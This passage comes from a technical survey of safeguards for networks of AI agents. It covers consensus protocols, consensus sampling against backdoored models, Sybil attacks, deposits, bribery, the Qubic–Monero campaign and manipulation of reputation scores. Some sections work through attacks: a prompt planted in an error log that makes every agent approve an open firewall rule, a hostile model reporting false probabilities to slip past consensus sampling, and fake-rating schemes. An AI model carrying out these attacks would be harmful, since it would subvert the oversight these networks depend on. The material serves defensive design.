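Text has no natural largest or smallest value, so a designer has to decide what "extreme" means. One option is to measure how far each answer's meaning is from the others', but "open the port" and "do not open the port" may get very similar scores. An unusual answer may also be the only correct one.

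Lee and colleagues instead treat an answer as extreme if the agent receiving it rates it as probably wrong. In their protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent solves the problem and scores its own answer from zero to one. It then scores its neighbours' answers in the same way, ignoring any confidence the neighbours report. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own. Finally, it reads the remaining answers with their scores and decides whether to revise its own.

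Because SAC discards answers only at the low end, it needs an (F + 1)-robust network instead of a (2F + 1)-robust one. A fully connected network of seven agents is 4-robust, which allows F = 3. However, SAC's guarantee is weaker than that of W-MSR. Every answer a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high, in that agent's own judgement, as the worst-scoring answer from any reliable agent. An agent with poor judgement may therefore still keep poor answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent could reject its neighbours' correct answers and keep its own wrong one.

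SAC kept the strong agents' accuracy between 77% and 80% in the test where false confidence roughly halved it under CP-WBFT. On 500 other mathematics problems, with small open models, SAC raised the weak agents' accuracy from about 43% to between 55% and 60%, and the strong agents' by a few points. In the competition test with GPT-5.6-sol, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 93%, which is far better than 10% but worse than if they had ignored all the other agents.

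The hostile agents in these tests repeated a weak model's answer to a different question, so a competent agent could reject the answer as off topic. Lee and colleagues did not test a carefully argued wrong answer, which might score well and pass the filter. SAC also lets agents read each other's answers, so a hostile agent may still persuade others, as it may when agents negotiate in words. With seven agents and six rounds, SAC makes 91 calls to language models for each question, compared with seven for independent answers.

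### Answering only where models overlap

The methods described so far are all designed to produce an answer. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes one that can decline to give one. It addresses harms that inspection may not reveal, such as a vulnerability in long code or a secret message in an image. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output, and a hostile model will often give its planted output a far higher probability than safe models do.

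The operator has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, but doesn't know which ones. The operator also sets a limit of R attempts. Each attempt goes as follows.

1. The procedure picks a model at random and draws an answer from it.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the k models would have produced that exact answer.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these figures divided by the average of all k.

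If no attempt succeeds, the procedure abstains. With two safe models and one hostile one, the models' probabilities for an ordinary repair script might be 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3. The two lowest average 0.225 and all three average 0.25, so the procedure accepts the script 90% of the time. For a script with a planted flaw, the hostile model's probability might be 0.9 and the safe models' 0.0001 each, so the procedure accepts it about once in 3,000 draws.

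The method guarantees that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This bound holds for every question and every definition of "unsafe", and nobody has to write the definition down. In a talk on the method, Kalai (2025) acknowledged that the bound means little when the safe models fail often. If a model has a 5% chance of yielding to a user who tries to bypass its safeguards, multiplying that by ten leaves almost no protection. The method is better suited to planted backdoors, because an attacker must put the same one into more than k − s models. It fails against attacks that work on all the models at once, as some attempts to bypass safeguards do.

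The price is refusals. If more than half the models are safe, the chance of abstaining is at most

(1 − Δ/s)^R

where Δ measures how much the safe models' output probabilities overlap, from zero for no overlap to one for identical models. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, this limit is 90% for one attempt, 35% for ten and 0.5% for 50. But 50 attempts also multiply the permitted risk by 50, so a one-in-a-million risk becomes one in 20,000.

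Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image requests. Two sources were ordinary samples from one image model, and the third used the same model to hide a credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return a compromised image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none, and its refusal rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. With only 30 requests, a true failure rate of up to 12% would be consistent with this result. The test also favoured the method, since the two safe sources were the same model and overlapped completely.

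Different language models may overlap very little on long text, because each can phrase the same answer in many ways. The overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the answer, until the procedure almost always refuses. The procedure works much better on short, tightly specified outputs, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. It would therefore suit a database repair better if the agents had to express the repair as a few standard settings.

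The method also depends on the models' probabilities being reported truthfully. If the hostile model runs on the attacker's machine, the attacker can have it propose the flawed script and report a probability of 0.0001, the same as the safe models give. Because all three figures are equal, the procedure accepts the script every time the hostile model proposes it. Self-reported confidence has the same weakness, and the remedy is again for a trusted operator to run the models, which lets the method tolerate a corrupted model but not a corrupted operator.

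### Choosing a method

For each method, the table lists the kind of attacker it can handle, the connections it needs, its overhead and a sign that it may be failing.

| Method | Attacker it can handle | Connections | Cost per question | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with weighted votes (Luo and colleagues) | Agents with less than a third of the weight, if the weights are fair | Leader to every follower | Another round of answers and votes for each failed leader | Repeated failed proposals, or a few agents with most of the weight |
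| DecentLLMs | A minority of workers and somewhat under half of evaluators | Workers to evaluators, and evaluators to each other, with timely messages | One call per worker and evaluator | A block of identical, extreme scores |
| CP-WBFT | Weak agents that report confidence honestly | Works best when all agents are connected | At least one call per agent | One very confident agent overrides the rest |
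| SAC | Up to F bad neighbours per agent, if their answers look wrong | (F + 1)-robust network | 91 calls for seven agents and six rounds | Strong agents become less accurate after the exchange |
| W-MSR | Up to F lying neighbours per agent | (2F + 1)-robust network | Simple arithmetic over many rounds | Groups settle on different numbers |
| Consensus sampling | Corrupted models, if enough others are safe | One trusted host for all models | Up to R drafts, each checked by every model | Frequent refusals |

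For numerical answers, W-MSR has the clearest guarantee and uses the fewest resources. For text, consensus sampling has the strongest guarantee, but only if one trusted operator runs every model and the outputs are short. A network whose members run their own models can't meet the first condition, so it has to rely on agents' judgements of each other's answers, as DecentLLMs and SAC do. The evidence for those two methods comes from tests against crude attacks.

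However the repair is selected, fixed code can put it to an approval vote before anyone applies it. An attacker who manipulated the selection then also needs a quorum to approve the result. This vote adds little if the same agents select and approve the repair, because a repair plausible enough to be selected will probably win their approval too. Reviewers that run different models and have not seen the earlier scores provide a better check.

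## Controlling who gets a vote, and what capture costs

The quorum rules rely on a known number of voters and a separate agent behind each vote. Neither is a safe assumption in a network that anyone can join. If the firewall panel accepted every reviewer with a signing key, an attacker could generate a thousand keys in seconds, register a thousand reviewers and outvote everyone else without hijacking agent C.

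### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities to gain votes or reputation. John Douceur of Microsoft Research analysed this in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) for networks whose members know each other only through messages and have no central authority to certify identities. These members can't see whether two identities belong to the same party. They can only set a test that uses up some resource, such as a puzzle that keeps a computer busy for a minute, and hope that no party can pass it for two identities at once.

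Douceur showed that testing identities with a computational puzzle limits an attacker very little. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so an attacker with 50 times that member's computing power can pass as 50 members. If the identities don't all take the test at the same moment, the attacker can use one computer to pass it for one identity after another, without limit. Letting members vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem, because an attacker with enough false identities can use them to vouch for any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless members have nearly equal resources and coordinate their tests closely, which he considered unrealistic.

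Extra identities are already common among AI agents. Moltbook, a social network for agents, had over 1.5 million of them, but according to Reid and colleagues, security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners. That is an average of 88 agents per owner. Running many agents is not an attack in itself, and the researchers may have missed some owners. But if Moltbook gave each agent a vote, the result would depend heavily on who had registered the most agents.

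Reid and colleagues suggest three controls. The first is proof of personhood, which allows each person a single root credential. The second is an identity system that ties every agent to its owner, so that others can see which agents share an owner. The third is statistical detection of accounts with suspiciously similar data or behaviour. Detection is probably less reliable for language models than for people, because honest agents that run the same model also behave alike.

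The first two controls need somebody to issue credentials. The technical standards exist, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted issuer for agents, and nothing like Let's Encrypt, the free service that issues security certificates to websites. Cancelling a credential is also difficult when no central provider is in contact with everyone who might check it. Current systems therefore make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

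### Making extra identities costly

A signing key proves that two messages came from the same identity, but anyone can easily create another identity by generating a new key. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems in which agents trade with each other, points out that registries that only tie identities to keys do not limit the influence of extra identities. A network therefore needs an admission gate that requires something harder to produce in bulk than a key. The table compares five such gates.

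| Gate | What an extra vote costs | Who can still buy or steal votes |
|---|---|---|
| Permissioned membership | An administrator's approval | Anyone who bribes the administrator or breaks into the member list |
| Verified human or company sponsors | One more verified sponsor | Anyone who rents or steals credentials, or sets up shell companies |
| Deposits | Money, which the attacker may get back | Anyone with capital or credit |
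| Proof of computing work | Hardware and electricity, or the rent for them | Owners of large data centres, and their customers |
| Capability tests | One more pass | Anyone with access to one capable model |

Hijacking an agent that the network has already admitted gets round all five gates.

Permissioned membership is the obvious choice for a company that runs all its own agents. The company issues every key, so an outsider can't add identities. The weak point is the member list, because an administrator who can add agents without anyone else's approval can add enough to control the network. Requiring a quorum to approve new members removes this single point of failure, but an attacker who controls the outcome of one decision can use it to admit accomplices and keep control of later ones.

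A sponsor gate suits a network of several organisations if it counts sponsors instead of agents. With the Moltbook figures, this would reduce 1.5 million votes to 17,000. Existing checks on people usually rely on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, which Reid and colleagues describe as hard to scale. The network has to check companies for common ownership, because one person can register several.

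Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, propose a stricter version that binds together the responsible user, the agent's code and an identity that others can hold to account. Binding the code prevents a sponsor from winning admission with one program and then replacing it with another. It shows which program is running, but not whether that program is honest or easy to manipulate.

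A network that requires deposits can make votes proportional to money, which removes the benefit of splitting a deposit among several identities. Sun and colleagues give the example of Kleros, which draws jurors to settle disputes. A juror's chance of selection depends on the amount deposited, so $10,000 under one name carries the same weight as $1,000 under each of ten names. Proof of computing work also removes the benefit of splitting if members must keep working to keep their votes. If they solve a puzzle only once, on joining, an attacker can reuse one computer for every identity, as Douceur described.

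Capability tests can exclude agents that would make too many honest mistakes, but they do not show how many separate parties control the agents that pass, because one party can use the same good model to pass for any number of identities. An applicant can also pass with a strong model and vote with another, so Sun and colleagues require evidence that the agent in service is the one that was tested. Some methods provide this evidence with trusted hardware, but a thousand copies of a good model would still pass legitimately.

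### The price of 51 votes

Suppose an open network has 100 honest votes, and an attacker adds its own. With H honest votes, the attacker's share exceeds t once it has added more than

H × t / (1 − t)

votes. For one third this is 50, for one half 100 and for two thirds 200. If each vote requires a deposit of $1,000, the prices are as follows.

| Share to exceed | Votes the attacker adds | Total votes | Deposits | What the attacker gains |
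|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 51 | 151 | $51,000 | Power to block decisions or split the network |
| One half | 101 | 201 | $101,000 | Control of any simple majority vote |
| Two thirds | 201 | 301 | $201,000 | Power to dictate decisions |

These figures assume that the quorum rises as members join, to 101 of 151 votes and 201 of 301. If it stayed at 67, the quorum for the original 100 members, the attacker could dictate decisions with 67 new votes.

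Hijacking takes fewer votes than buying, because each hijacked agent also takes a vote away from the honest side. In the original 100-agent network, 34 hijacked agents are enough to block or split. An attacker that hijacks 40 needs to buy only 81 votes to exceed two thirds, compared with 201 if it hijacks none.

A flaw shared by all the agents makes the deposit almost irrelevant. Suppose all 100 honest agents run the same model, and an attacker spends $5,000 finding an instruction that makes the model approve an open firewall rule. The attacker hides it in the error log and gets 100 approvals at $50 each, without depositing anything. In a network of 1,000 such agents, the same instruction costs $5 per vote, while buying enough votes to dictate the outcome would take over $2 million in deposits. Adding members therefore raises the total cost of buying control, but it also lowers the cost of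 each hijacked vote unless the new members have different weaknesses.

Penalties don't help much here either. The deposits belong to the hijacked agents' owners, so the victims pay. And if each agent casts a single vote for the bad rule, it hasn't violated the protocol, so the network has no proof of misconduct to justify a penalty.

### Recurring rewards and a one-off gain

If an attacker can withdraw its deposits after using them to buy votes, the votes cost it only the interest on that money. At 5% a year, borrowing $51,000 for a week costs about $49.

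Eric Budish, an economist, made a general version of this argument about Bitcoin in 2018, and *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) restates it. Where anyone can join, members keep arriving until the rewards only just cover the cost of taking part. An attack then costs

A × d × T

where d is the total reward that the network pays all its members per unit of time, T is the length of the attack, and A is the attacker's resources as a multiple of what members normally hold. In the example, members who break even on $100,000 of deposits at 5% earn $5,000 a year between them. An attacker with 51 votes has A = 0.51, so a week costs 0.51 × $5,000 / 52, which is again about $49.

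To deter attacks by this means alone, the cost has to exceed whatever the attacker stands to gain. *Pravuil* (2021) gives Budish's condition as

reward per block > gain from the attack / duration of the attack

where a block is one batch of recorded transactions, and the duration allows for any rewards the attacker collects on the way. The reward is a recurring expense, while the gain comes once. If a week's control of the example network were worth $1 million to somebody, the network would have to pay its members about $102 million a year, every year, whether or not anyone attacked.

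The argument assumes free entry and no consequences after the attack. Companies that vote to protect their own servers have reasons to take part besides the reward, and a closed network doesn't have to outbid every potential attacker. *Pravuil* cites a later analysis that found permissioned blockchains could be cheaper than open ones in Budish's model. For an open network, the argument implies that most of the deterrence has to come from the consequences the attacker faces afterwards.

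### Taking the attacker's deposit

Bitcoin's creator suggested one such consequence, that an attack would destroy the value of the attacker's own coins. But a price crash would hurt honest owners just as much, and Budish and colleagues note that the evidence for such crashes is weak. Slashing, which confiscates the attacker's deposit, targets the attacker more precisely. Budish and colleagues ask when a protocol can make every attack on agreement expensive for the attacker without harming honest members, and the answer depends on three conditions.

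| Messages | Honest members with a stake in the network | Attacker's share of resources | Can a protocol guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive within a known time | May be inactive at times | At least one half | No |
| May be late by an unknown amount | Always active | At least one third | No |
| Arrive within a known time | Always active | Less than two thirds | Yes, with deposits and slashing |

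The second row assumes that the network must keep reaching decisions against any attacker with less than a third of the resources.

In the first case, suppose an attacker controls half the members, and the two halves stop communicating and carry on separately. Later the attacker's half publishes its record, which conflicts with the honest one. A member who was away can't tell which half was honest, because each did what it should do when the other goes offline. Any rule that punished the attacker would punish the honest half if the roles were reversed. This rules out slashing in networks such as Bitcoin, where members may come and go.

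In the second case, the attacker splits the network while messages are late, and may sell its deposit before the proof of its guilt arrives. Budish and colleagues prove that no protocol can ensure the attacker suffers any loss in this setting, even by harming honest members too.

The protocol that establishes the third result uses two limits on delay. The shorter one, perhaps seconds, sets the normal pace. The longer one, perhaps days or weeks, is the time within which honest members can reach each other during an attack, by telephone if necessary. They must receive the proof of guilt before the attacker can withdraw its deposits, then agree on a new record that leaves those deposits out. With two rounds of voting, too few members may hold the proof, so the protocol uses three. A network that follows this approach should make withdrawals slower than its emergency communications.

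The guarantee can cover larger attackers if the network accepts more stalling. A network that only has to keep running against attackers with less than 20% of the deposits can raise its quorum and punish attackers with anything under 80%. With the usual settings, however, the guarantee doesn't cover the attacker with 201 votes out of 301. That attacker holds 66.8% of the deposits, just over two thirds, so it may not lose any of its $201,000.

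The requirement that honest members are always active is hard for AI agents to meet. An outage at a model provider can take many honest agents offline at once, which gives the attacker a larger share of the members still active.

### Silence costs almost nothing

Slashing needs evidence, and an attacker that only withholds votes leaves none. It never signs conflicting votes, and other members can't distinguish its silence from a slow connection. Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024) calculate in *STAKESURE* that slashing raises the cost of breaking agreement to a third of all deposits, but they leave out attacks that withhold votes for this reason. An attacker with over a third of deposits can stop every decision by not voting. In the example, 51 silent votes would stop the network for about $49 a week.

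Ethereum, a large blockchain that relies on deposits, gradually reduces the deposits of members who seem inactive, which makes it expensive to block the network for long. Honest members also lose money when their connection or provider fails, so an agent network that copied this rule would need to keep the penalties for ordinary outages mild.

A network can also reduce what an attacker stands to gain. According to Deb and colleagues, Ethereum secured about $410 billion of assets with only $33 billion of deposits in June 2023. They argue that this was less alarming than it looks, because honest members recalculate every transfer and reject invalid ones. Even a large attacker therefore can't simply take all the assets, but it can profit by reversing a recent payment after somebody has handed over cash or goods in return. Deb and colleagues propose that the recipient of a payment wait to hand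 anything over until a conflicting record would have come to light.

Agents can apply the same rule to actions they cannot undo. Before deleting a backup, the network could wait long enough for a conflicting certificate to surface. The wait would not prevent a bad decision that has a single, undisputed certificate.

### Bribes

Paying existing members may be cheaper for an attacker than becoming a majority of them. Deb and colleagues describe a bribe that can cost almost nothing. Suppose each of 100 members has deposited $1,000 in the network's own currency and earns $1 for honest work. The currency becomes worthless if an attack succeeds, and the network does not slash deposits. The attacker promises everyone who joins the attack $2 if it fails and one cent if it succeeds.

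| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Member refuses the bribe | $1,001 | $0 |
| Member accepts the bribe | $1,002 | $0.01 |

Accepting pays slightly more in both columns, so a member who cares only about money accepts, whatever the others do. Once 34 have accepted, the attack succeeds and the attacker owes them 34 cents in total. The members together lose $100,000, but no single member can prevent this by refusing.

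Slashing removes the trap because an honest member keeps the $1,000 even if the attack succeeds, while a bribed one loses it. Each bribe therefore has to exceed $1,000, and 34 of them cost over $34,000. As with hijacked agents, though, slashing works only for offences that the network can prove. A member who takes money to approve an unsafe firewall rule signs one ordinary vote and can say that its model made a mistake.

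Spreading votes among many small members may make bribery easier. In Budish's analysis, bribing miners (the members of a proof-of-work network) to attack costs at most the income they miss during the attack plus the fall in their future earnings. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) argues that small miners will accept much less, because each has little effect on whether the attack succeeds and most of the damage falls on others. The argument assumes that members have no loyalty to the network and no legal liability, which is more plausible for anonymous miners than for companies under contract.

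### Qubic's campaign against Monero

In 2025 one blockchain network used other people's computers to disrupt another, Monero. Monero is a digital currency whose voters qualify by doing computing work. These voters, called miners, compete to solve puzzles, and the winner adds the next block of transactions. Members follow the chain with the most work behind it instead of collecting votes for a certificate. If a chain with more work appears, they discard their latest blocks and switch to it, which is called a reorganisation. A miner can exploit this through selfish mining, hiding new blocks and releasing them later so that rivals' blocks are discarded.

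Qubic, the attacking network, had its miners mine Monero. It reported selling the Monero they earned to pay them bonuses and buy back its own currency. In August it announced a "51% takeover". Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, tested this claim by combining records from Monero nodes, Qubic's instructions to its miners, data from Monero users and keys that Qubic later disclosed. They attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks to Qubic, or 23.4%. Its share exceeded 50% in a few individual hours but never reached 51% over a day or a week.

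Qubic still caused damage. In quiet periods, the branches that Monero discarded were almost always one block long, but during the campaign they were longer and more frequent. This made a payment that seemed settled after one or two blocks more likely to disappear from the record, at least temporarily.

The campaign did not pay for itself in Monero. In ten periods of apparent selfish mining, Qubic had 28.3% of the computing power but earned 25.1% of the blocks that Monero should have produced. Monero's puzzles then became easier because block production had slowed, which let Qubic recover part of the loss. Overall, Qubic earned 11,045 blocks, 4.0% fewer than the 11,505 that Lee and Kim would expect from honest mining. The standard theory of selfish mining predicts a loss for a miner of that size whose blocks usually reach others late, as Qubic's did.

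Lee and Kim suggest that Qubic may have been partly seeking publicity. If so, the publicity did not support the price of Qubic's currency, which fell 43% between 1 August and 17 October, while Monero's fell 1%. They caution that prices don't show whether Qubic benefited in other ways. Researchers also have to infer Qubic's strategy from records that are missing some discarded blocks. Monero users made this harder by intercepting Qubic's internal messages and trying to publish its hidden blocks early, until Qubic encrypted the messages and left out the transactions needed to rebuild the blocks.

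An attacker with 23% of the votes could not block or split a network that uses a two-thirds quorum, so the damage does not carry over directly, but Qubic's recruitment method does. Qubic paid people who already owned machines for their computing power, and its share in single hours was sometimes more than twice its average. A network that admits agents by computing work has to withstand an attacker's peak share, because the attacker needs control only while one important decision is being made. The network also cannot confiscate the computers afterwards.

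### Cheaper tests

A capability test becomes less effective at limiting who gets a vote as models that can pass it become cheaper to run. Suppose a network's test has 100 questions, and a model good enough to pass costs 30 cents a question. Passing the test for 201 identities then costs $6,030. If the price of running a model that good fell tenfold each year, the total would be about $603 after one year and $60 after two.

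The network can set harder test questions, but it has to keep replacing them, and each time the test gets harder it excludes some honest agents that run cheaper models. A test is better used to check competence, alongside a deposit or sponsor requirement that limits the number of identities.

Falling prices probably help attackers who hijack agents too, since much of the work of finding a shared flaw is trying many inputs on a copy of the model. At the same assumed rate, the $5,000 search in the earlier example would cost $500 a year later. The deposit would still be $1,000 per vote, so the gap between the cost of buying votes and the cost of hijacking them would widen.

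### If signatures fail

Certificates, sponsor credentials and proofs of guilt work only if nobody can sign with another agent's key. An attacker who could forge signatures would not have to buy, bribe or hijack anyone. It could fill in a certificate for the open firewall by itself, or forge two conflicting votes in an honest agent's name, and the network would then confiscate that agent's deposit for the conflicting votes.

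Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, so readers cannot tell from the announcement whether signatures are affected or whether any particular agent network is exposed. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which use different mathematics and are also designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

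A signature scheme labelled "post-quantum" can still be vulnerable to attack. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with the model Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens the post-quantum signature scheme HAWK. No production system was affected, but an operator who had adopted HAWK early would have had to replace it.

An agent network can prepare without knowing which algorithms are weak. The operator needs a list of every place where the network relies on a signature, including sponsor credentials and trusted hardware, and a tested way to replace each agent's key. While the network switches to a new signature scheme, each vote can carry both an old and a new signature, and the network can reject any vote that doesn't have both. An attacker would then have to break both schemes to forge a vote. Old certificates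 also need new signatures while members can still trust the old ones. Otherwise, an attacker could later forge certificates for decisions that were never made.

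## Weighting votes by reputation

Many designs weight each eligible agent's vote by a reputation score, a number that summarises the agent's past conduct. In the firewall example, a reviewer that has caught many unsafe rules might get three votes, while a reviewer that joined yesterday might get one. An attacker who can manipulate the scores can therefore gain votes without adding or hijacking an agent.

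### How a network builds a score

A reputation score starts from a record of who dealt with whom and how it went. Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a format for these records in a marketplace where agents hire each other. Every hour or day, each agent sends the marketplace a signed report on every agent it has hired. For each type of task, the report gives the number of jobs, the number that succeeded, and totals for quality, delay, cost and risk. Only the hiring agent reports on results, but the hired agent may confirm how many jobs it received. The marketplace audits a random 1% to 5% of these relationships.

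Short records can mislead, so the marketplace smooths the success rate. In the simplest version it calculates

(successes + 1) / (jobs + 2)

An agent that succeeds in its only job scores 67%, while one with 90 successes in 100 jobs scores 89%, so a single lucky job doesn't put the newcomer ahead of the veteran.

Praise from a reliable agent should also count for more than praise from an unknown one. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduced an influential way to do this for file-sharing networks, which were full of fake files. EigenTrust gives each member a single trust value based on its upload history, and other members use these values to choose where to download from. In simulations, this significantly reduced the number of fake files.

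EigenTrust calculates the values by power iteration, which repeats one step until the numbers stop changing. Suppose three agents each start with a third of the trust. Agent A rates B and C equally highly, so in every round it passes half its trust to each. B rates only C highly and passes all its trust to C, while C rates only A highly and passes all its trust to A. The shares settle at 40% for A, 20% for B and 40% for C. B ends up with the least because it receives only half of A's trust.

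Krishanamachari and Rajesh add a baseline, so that agents nobody has rated yet do not score zero:

x = αPᵀx + (1 − α)v

Here x is the list of scores, P records how each agent divides its trust, v is the baseline, and α is the fraction of the score that comes from other agents. One run of this calculation scores how often agents get work, another scores how well they do it, and the final score combines the two. An agent gets a middling score if it gets a lot of work but does it badly, or if it does good work but gets little of it.

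In the same proposal, reports lose weight with age, with a fixed half-life of between one and seven days. With a seven-day half-life, a report has half its original weight after one week and a sixteenth after four. A longer half-life would let an agent keep a good reputation based on old behavior. But a short one also makes bad ratings fade quickly, so an offender may only have to behave well for a month to recover its reputation.

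### From score to voting weight

The simplest way to weight votes by reputation is to make the weight of each agent's vote proportional to its score. The quorum rules still apply, with weight in place of the number of agents, so a network with unpredictable delays can tolerate Byzantine agents that hold less than a third of the total weight.

Those agents may be few. Suppose ten veterans in a network of 100 each have a weight of 6, and the other 90 agents each have a weight of 1. The total weight is 150, the fault budget is 49 and the quorum is 100. An attacker who hijacks nine veterans controls a weight of 54, which is enough to block decisions or split the network. With equal votes, the attacker would have needed 34 agents. A cap on each agent's weight limits this effect but also reduces the benefit of using reputation.

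All honest agents must also use the same weights, or they may disagree about whether a certificate has enough votes to be valid. The network therefore has to agree on the weights before each vote and keep them fixed until the vote is over.

### How attackers manipulate scores

Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, classify the many ways to attack such systems. Perhaps the most obvious is mutual praise, in which accomplices or fake identities rate each other highly. Suppose 900 of 1,000 agents are fakes that rate only each other, and no honest agent rates them. If every agent gets an equal share of the baseline, the fakes' combined share of the score, s, satisfies

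s = αs + (1 − α) × 0.9

The solution is s = 0.9 for any α below one, so the fakes hold 90% of the score without any honest recommendations. If only verified agents receive the baseline, the fakes' share is zero. Krishanamachari and Rajesh allow either choice. They also limit the influence of new agents for several reporting periods, which only delays a patient attacker.

An attacker can also increase its share of the vote by slandering honest agents, without gaining any weight or adding any agents. Suppose the attacker holds 25% of the voting weight and honest agents hold 75%. If false complaints halve the honest agents' weight, the attacker's share rises to 25 / 62.5, or 40%, which is well over a third.

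An agent with a bad record can also start again under a new name. It gains voting weight by doing so whenever newcomers start with a higher score than its own. A network can remove this incentive by giving newcomers no more weight than its worst known offenders, but honest newcomers then have less influence because of other agents' misconduct.

The hardest attack to prevent is one in which an agent behaves well until it can profit from a betrayal. Suppose an agent with a good score earns $50 a month more than one without. At an interest rate of 1% a month, that extra income is worth $5,000 today if it continues indefinitely. A betrayal that permanently ruined the score would cost the agent's owner $5,000, but an owner who can register a new agent and rebuild the score in six months would lose only about $300.

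An attacker needs to control 34 agents to split a network of 100 equally weighted ones. Betraying the network costs the attacker $170,000 if its agents can't recover their reputations, and $10,200 if they can start again. If the decision is worth $1 million to the attacker, betrayal is profitable in both cases. Before the betrayal, the attacker's agents earn the same income as honest ones. They also behave well, so no analysis of their past conduct can reveal the plan.

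Gradual scoring makes betrayal cheaper still. Many systems update a score with a moving average:

new score = β × old score + (1 − β) × latest result

With β = 0.95, an agent with a score of 1 still has 0.95 after one bad vote, and its score doesn't fall below half until the 14th. A network can instead cut the score sharply after a single proven offence. But a single unsafe vote does not prove an offence, which is also a problem for confiscating deposits.

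### Which scores can resist fake identities

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that every symmetric score is vulnerable to a Sybil attack, which uses fake identities to exploit the score. They distinguished these scores from some that fake identities can't exploit. Traupman explains in a later paper that a score is symmetric if swapping the agents' labels doesn't change it, so that it depends only on the pattern of ratings.

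An attacker can attack a symmetric reputation rule, which scores agents only by the pattern of ratings between them, by copying that pattern. It creates a fake twin for every agent in the network, and for every rating between two agents it creates the same rating between their twins. The twin of the most respected agent then has the same position in the fake network as the original has in the real one, so a symmetric rule must give both the same score. The only symmetric rules that escape this attack give every agent the same score, which makes them useless for measuring reputation.

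A score avoids this problem if it starts from an agent the user trusts to be honest. An agent can calculate scores from its own point of view, starting with the contacts it already trusts. A fake network has no connection to those contacts unless one of them, or somebody they trust, vouches for it. Cheng and Friedman showed that certain asymmetric scores of this kind are Sybil-proof, according to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021).

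One example uses maximum flow. Each rating is like a pipe with a limited capacity, and an agent's score is the largest amount of trust that can flow to it from A. Suppose A trusts B with a capacity of 10, and B trusts the attacker with a capacity of 5. The attacker creates 1,000 fake agents and rates each of them at a million. Any trust that reaches the fakes must still pass through B's rating of the attacker, so they can receive at most 5 between them.

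This limit on the total holds only if A calculates the flow to all the fakes at once. If A calculates each score separately, it reuses the same capacity each time, and each of the 1,000 fakes can score 5. That is harmless when A is choosing one partner, because no fake scores higher than the attacker could alone. But if A uses the scores as voting weights, the fakes can have a combined weight of 5,000.

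A more basic problem with using such scores for voting is that A and B start from different contacts, so they will calculate different scores and may disagree about whether the same votes form a quorum. The network can solve this by having every agent start from one agreed list of trusted agents, such as one agent from each member organisation. Every agent then calculates the same weights, but whoever controls the listed agents controls where all the trust begins. The flow limit also doesn't protect against an agent that earned its trust honestly and then turns hostile.

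### Ratings in the ERC-8004 registry

The largest body of evidence on agents' ratings comes from ERC-8004, a public standard launched in January 2026 for registering and rating AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. Anyone can rate an agent except its owner or operator, who can get around this rule by using a new account. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May. They found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings.

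The ratings do not share a scale. The standard lets users record anything from a score out of 100 to a response time or a sum of money, and even ratings with the same label may be out of 5 or out of 100. An average of such numbers means little, and it is also easy to change. If an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, an attacker can move the mean to any target τ by adding one rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

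The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Limiting ratings to 0–100 would prevent this, but the typical agent on each blockchain would still need only one extra rating of 100 to reach an average of 90. A rating costs about 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.4 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.3 cents on Base.

To find fake reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced the account that first sent money to each reviewer. They treated reviewers as suspicious if their money came from the same original account, directly or through other accounts. The table shows how far these reviewers' ratings reached.

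| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected reviewers, as a share of all reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Suspected ratings, as a share of all ratings | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with at least one suspected rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| The same, for agents with a valid registration and a declared service | 81.0% | 90.6% | 94.4% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once suspected ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

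On Ethereum, the suspected ratings were concentrated on the agents that customers were most likely to use. When those agents also had ratings from other reviewers, the suspected ratings raised the average score by a median of 15.9 points. On BNB Smart Chain, suspected ratings more often lowered scores, with a median effect of 9.1 points.

The detection method can flag honest reviewers and miss attackers. A currency exchange may send money to thousands of unrelated customers from one account, and the method would group them together. Xiong and colleagues do not discuss this case or estimate how many honest reviewers they flagged. An attacker who funds each account from a different source would escape detection. The percentages are therefore estimates of suspicious activity, not of proven fraud.

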